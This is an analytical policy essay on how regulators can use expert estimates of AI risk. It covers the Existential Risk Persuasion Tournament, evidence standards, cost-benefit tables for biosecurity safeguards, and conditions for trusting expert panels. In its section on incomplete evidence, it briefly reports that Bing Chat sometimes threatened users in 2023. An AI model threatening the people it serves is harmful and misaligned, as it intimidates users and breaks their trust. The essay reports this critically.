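Morgan separates topics on which experts know enough to support predictions from topics on which they don't. The objection to acting on experts' estimates is strongest for extinction, where they lack that knowledge. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 still ran from 0.25% to 12% after months of discussion. An official could justify almost any policy by choosing a figure from that range.

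The objection is much weaker for the steps of a risk model. Police and security firms have records of how often phishing attempts succeed, and researchers can test how much a language model helps. About 60 observed attempts would usually be enough to tell a success rate of 25% from one of 40%. The estimate of total risk can still be too low if the risk model leaves out a route to harm.

For choices among interventions, the objection holds only in part, because experts may be wrong about the size of a risk but right about the share of it that a safeguard removes. If a check on orders of genetic material stops 70% of suspicious purchases, it may remove a similar share of the risk from that route whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%, and inspectors can measure the 70% by placing test orders. Defining the risk without the safeguard is harder. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed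 that companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of developing a product, so AI has no clear "no mitigation" baseline. The organisers therefore have to tell the experts which protections to assume are already in place.

### Acting while the evidence is incomplete

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that if governments demand strong evidence before they make any rule, the evidence may never appear. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Industries, including tobacco, have often called for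 more research to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on some uses of a model is a substantive rule, while a duty to register the model or report incidents is a process rule. In their view, a lack of knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 process rules.

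Evidence that is too weak to justify a safeguard can still justify a reporting duty. Suppose a safeguard costs €400 million and has a 30% chance of saving €1 billion. Otherwise it saves nothing. The expected saving is €300 million, so the regulator should reject it. Now suppose a reporting duty would reveal in advance whether the safeguard will work. The regulator would then adopt the safeguard only if it will work, for a net gain of €600 million. This makes the reporting duty worth up to 0.3 × €600 million, or €180 million.

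The duty is that useful only if the reports are informative and the regulator has the power and staff to act on them. Casper and colleagues also understate the burden of some process rules. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is fair for filling in a form, but an independent risk assessment can delay a product by months. They respond that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this.

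The opposing camp is closer to this position than the argument suggests. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) say that policy should both rest on evidence and help produce it, and suggest that policymakers look for ways to get evidence faster when experts disagree about a risk. A 2024 article by much of the same group had asked for a "high evidentiary standard" before "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticised its milestones as too vague and pointed out that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies. But a duty to report incidents is hardly "highly committal", so both groups could support it. Neither group is a neutral judge of expert surveys, since Casper co-wrote the study by Saeri and colleagues and Bommasani co-wrote the one by Uuk and colleagues.

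Morgan recommends elicitation only when the best available research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision, and warns that it is neither a cheap nor an easy alternative to research. If a six-month laboratory trial could answer the question and the decision can wait a year, the regulator should pay for the trial. If a company plans to release a model next month, an expert panel may be the best source the regulator can get.

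### A worked decision

A safeguard is worth its cost if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the fall in the probability of a disaster, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the safeguard. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity forecasts, described earlier, implied a fall of 0.85 percentage points, or 850 expected deaths a year, if AI has the assumed ability to help non-experts make a virus, and 170 if there is a one-in-five chance that it does.

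To compare deaths with a cost in euros, someone has to decide how much to spend on preventing one death. Suppose a parliament has chosen €5 million (an invented figure). This table shows how much the safeguards could cost if the experts are right, and if the true fall in probability is ten or a hundred times smaller:

| Fall in annual probability | Expected deaths prevented if AI has the ability | With a one-in-five chance of the ability | Highest annual cost worth paying |
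|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 points | 850 | 170 | €850 million |
| 0.085 points | 85 | 17 | €85 million |
| 0.0085 points | 8.5 | 1.7 | €8.5 million |

If the safeguards cost €5 million a year, they are worth having in every row, so the regulator doesn't need to know which row is correct. At €50 million, they are still worth having if the experts' estimate is ten times too high, but not if it is a hundred times too high. At €400 million, the case for them depends on the experts being roughly right.

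An error of this size is quite possible. Forecasters of the laboratory trial described earlier expected about five times as many beginners to succeed with language models as actually did. If the true fall were instead ten times larger than the estimate, the safeguards would be worth up to €8.5 billion a year, and a regulator that had rejected them at €2 billion would have made a serious mistake. The estimated loss may also be too low, since 100,000 deaths is the minimum for the epidemics in the question. If these epidemics killed a million people on average, the larger loss would cancel out a tenfold overestimate of the probability.

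A regulator that considers the three rows equally likely could also average them, which gives a limit of about €315 million. Safeguards costing €200 million would then be worth their cost on average, although they would cost more than they save in two of the three rows. The average is a reasonable guide when the regulator can easily repeal the rule. When a rule would close companies or end a line of research for good, the regulator has more reason to prefer a choice that would be right in most of the rows. Waiting can also have permanent effects, such as deaths in an epidemic that the safeguards might have prevented.

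When the risk is extinction, dividing the estimated benefit by a hundred no longer separates good measures from bad ones. A measure that lowers the chance of losing eight billion people by just 0.01 percentage points prevents 800,000 expected deaths. A hundredth of that is 8,000, which at €5 million each would justify spending €40 billion. Almost any measure passes this test, including two that contradict each other. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is to exist. The test also doesn't check whether a measure lowers the risk or raises it, which is part of the dispute over restrictions on AI development.

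### Conditions for relying on a panel

A regulator has good reason to rely on a panel's estimates when these conditions hold:

1. The question matches a decision that the authority can make. If experts estimate the effect of worldwide screening and the authority can only require it in one country, officials have to guess the rest.
2. The organisers document how they chose the panel, and its members declare their interests. Without this, outsiders can't judge whether the panel leaned one way from the start. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* likewise describes a written log of the main judgments as critical.
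3. The organisers publish the spread of the answers and the reasons of those who disagreed. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than official consensus documents suggest. An average can hide the one expert who has noticed a danger that the others missed.
4. The choice holds across the plausible range of estimates, or the authority explains why it accepts the gamble. Otherwise, an opponent can overturn the decision by quoting another member of the same panel.
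5. The organisers keep factual estimates apart from value judgments. If they don't, the panel's own tolerance for risk can end up in the law without anyone having voted for it.
6. The authority names indicators that it will check and a date for repeating the exercise. A forecast made for the models of 2025 may otherwise still be guiding decisions in 2030.
7. The authority also has other evidence, such as test results, incident records or experiments. If the experts share a mistake, only outside evidence will reveal it.

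### Is a 10% risk intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", and that this would probably trigger mandatory mitigation. In their conclusion, they write "most" instead of "many". As evidence, they cite two documents about dams in the United States, the Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines for protecting the public and an explanation of the Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines.

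The study meets some of the conditions well. The researchers documented their recruitment and published the data, the intervals and many of the experts' reasons. They declared interests less thoroughly, stating only that some panel members who are also authors may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI.

The claim is weakest in its link to a decision. The comparison with dams has the same weakness as the one with nuclear power and aviation, because a limit for a single installation doesn't apply to worldwide categories of harm. A dam-safety guideline also helps an agency decide whether to repair a particular dam, but nobody owns "competitive dynamics", and the study does not specify a remedy.

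The claim also combines a factual estimate with a value judgment. The experts estimated probabilities but were not asked what level of risk is tolerable. The dam agencies chose their limits for dams, and a limit for AI would need its own justification.

How wrong the estimate can be before the claim fails depends on the kind of catastrophe. A 10% chance of a million deaths means 100,000 expected deaths over five years. Even if the panel overestimated the probability a hundredfold, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, and few governments would ignore that. But the study also counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. Since 2005, at least three hurricanes have each cost the United States more than that, and the country tolerates the risk of another. The 10% covers both kinds of outcome, so nobody can tell which comparison applies.

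The panel's figures are therefore a good reason for governments to study these risks soon and to demand information from developers. They don't establish that the risks exceed any limit a public body has set for AI.

### How much evidence each use needs

The evidence a regulator needs depends on what a mistake would cost and how easily it could undo the decision:

| Use of the results | Evidence that is enough | Where the AI studies stand |
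|---|---|---|
| Setting an agenda | Ratings of whole risks by a documented panel, with the spread of answers | Saeri and colleagues' ratings can identify a leading group of risks, but not their exact order |
| Requiring information | A serious disagreement that the information could help to settle, at a modest cost | Enough for incident reports and risk assessments |
| Choosing safeguards | Estimates of the risk with and without each safeguard, its cost, and a sensitivity test | A start for biological risk, but only for a combined package |
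| Setting a binding threshold | A measurable indicator with a tested link to harm, several independent sources, and a publicly chosen level of tolerable risk | Not enough in any of the studies |

If a regulator puts the wrong risk at the top of its agenda, it wastes some of its analysts' time. If it sets a binding threshold in the wrong place, it may ban a harmless product or approve a dangerous one, and companies will have built their plans around the rule.

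Uuk and colleagues' survey is more useful for requiring information than for choosing safeguards. Incident reports, risk assessments, third-party audits and whistleblower protections are among its eight priority measures, and all four closely match items on Casper and colleagues' list. The survey doesn't show how much any of these would reduce risk, but they would all produce information, so a regulator can justify them with weaker evidence. If a bad audit result blocks a release, however, the audit becomes a substantive measure and needs a stronger case.

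A panel's probability would make a poor binding threshold. If the law banned any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a major attack, a ban could depend on the difference between 0.9% and 1.1%, which no panel can detect. A test score is easier to check, and experts can help choose the score at which extra duties begin, but the score has to be a good guide to harm. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, but they consider one of little use for policy. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that forecast, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which is also why they doubt its use for policy.

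If a regulator has evidence for only the first two uses but fears a disaster within weeks, it can impose a short restriction that expires unless new evidence supports it. A 60-day delay costs the developer much less than a ban and gives the regulator time to run tests. The expiry date is important because the regulator must justify the restriction again to renew it.

### What experts can settle and what they can't

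Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that whoever wants a restriction must justify it. If a government bans the open release of advanced models, for example, researchers and small companies lose tools they rely on. The government owes them an explanation, and a median expert estimate of 1.25% does not provide one.

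Taken literally, this principle would block much ordinary regulation, since reasonable people also dispute the side effects of medicines. It also leaves out the people whom a release puts at risk without their consent. The demand for an explanation is sound, though, because if a regulator publishes the reasoning behind an estimate, a company can challenge a particular step or piece of evidence, and a court can judge whether the regulator answered the challenge.

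Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, how far a safeguard would reduce it, and which observations would change their minds. A parliament, or an authority that answers to one, should decide questions of value, such as how much risk is tolerable and whether a measure violates people's rights even if its benefits exceed its costs. Saeri and colleagues similarly describe their panel's disagreements about who is vulnerable as largely empirical, and those about who is responsible as largely normative.

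Experts may still have moral arguments worth hearing. In the flame-retardant study, one or a few participants argued that it was ethical to restrict the chemicals before there was enough proof of toxic effects. Officials should consider that argument on its merits, without giving special weight to how many toxicologists agree with it.

If a parliament sets the value of preventing a death, say €5 million, before the panel reports, nobody can adjust it afterwards to get the answer they want. The authority can then combine that value with the panel's estimates and publish both. It can still reject a safeguard that passes the calculation, but it should state whether it doubts the estimate or gives more weight to something else, such as open research. It should support any doubts with evidence, and voters can judge its priorities for themselves.
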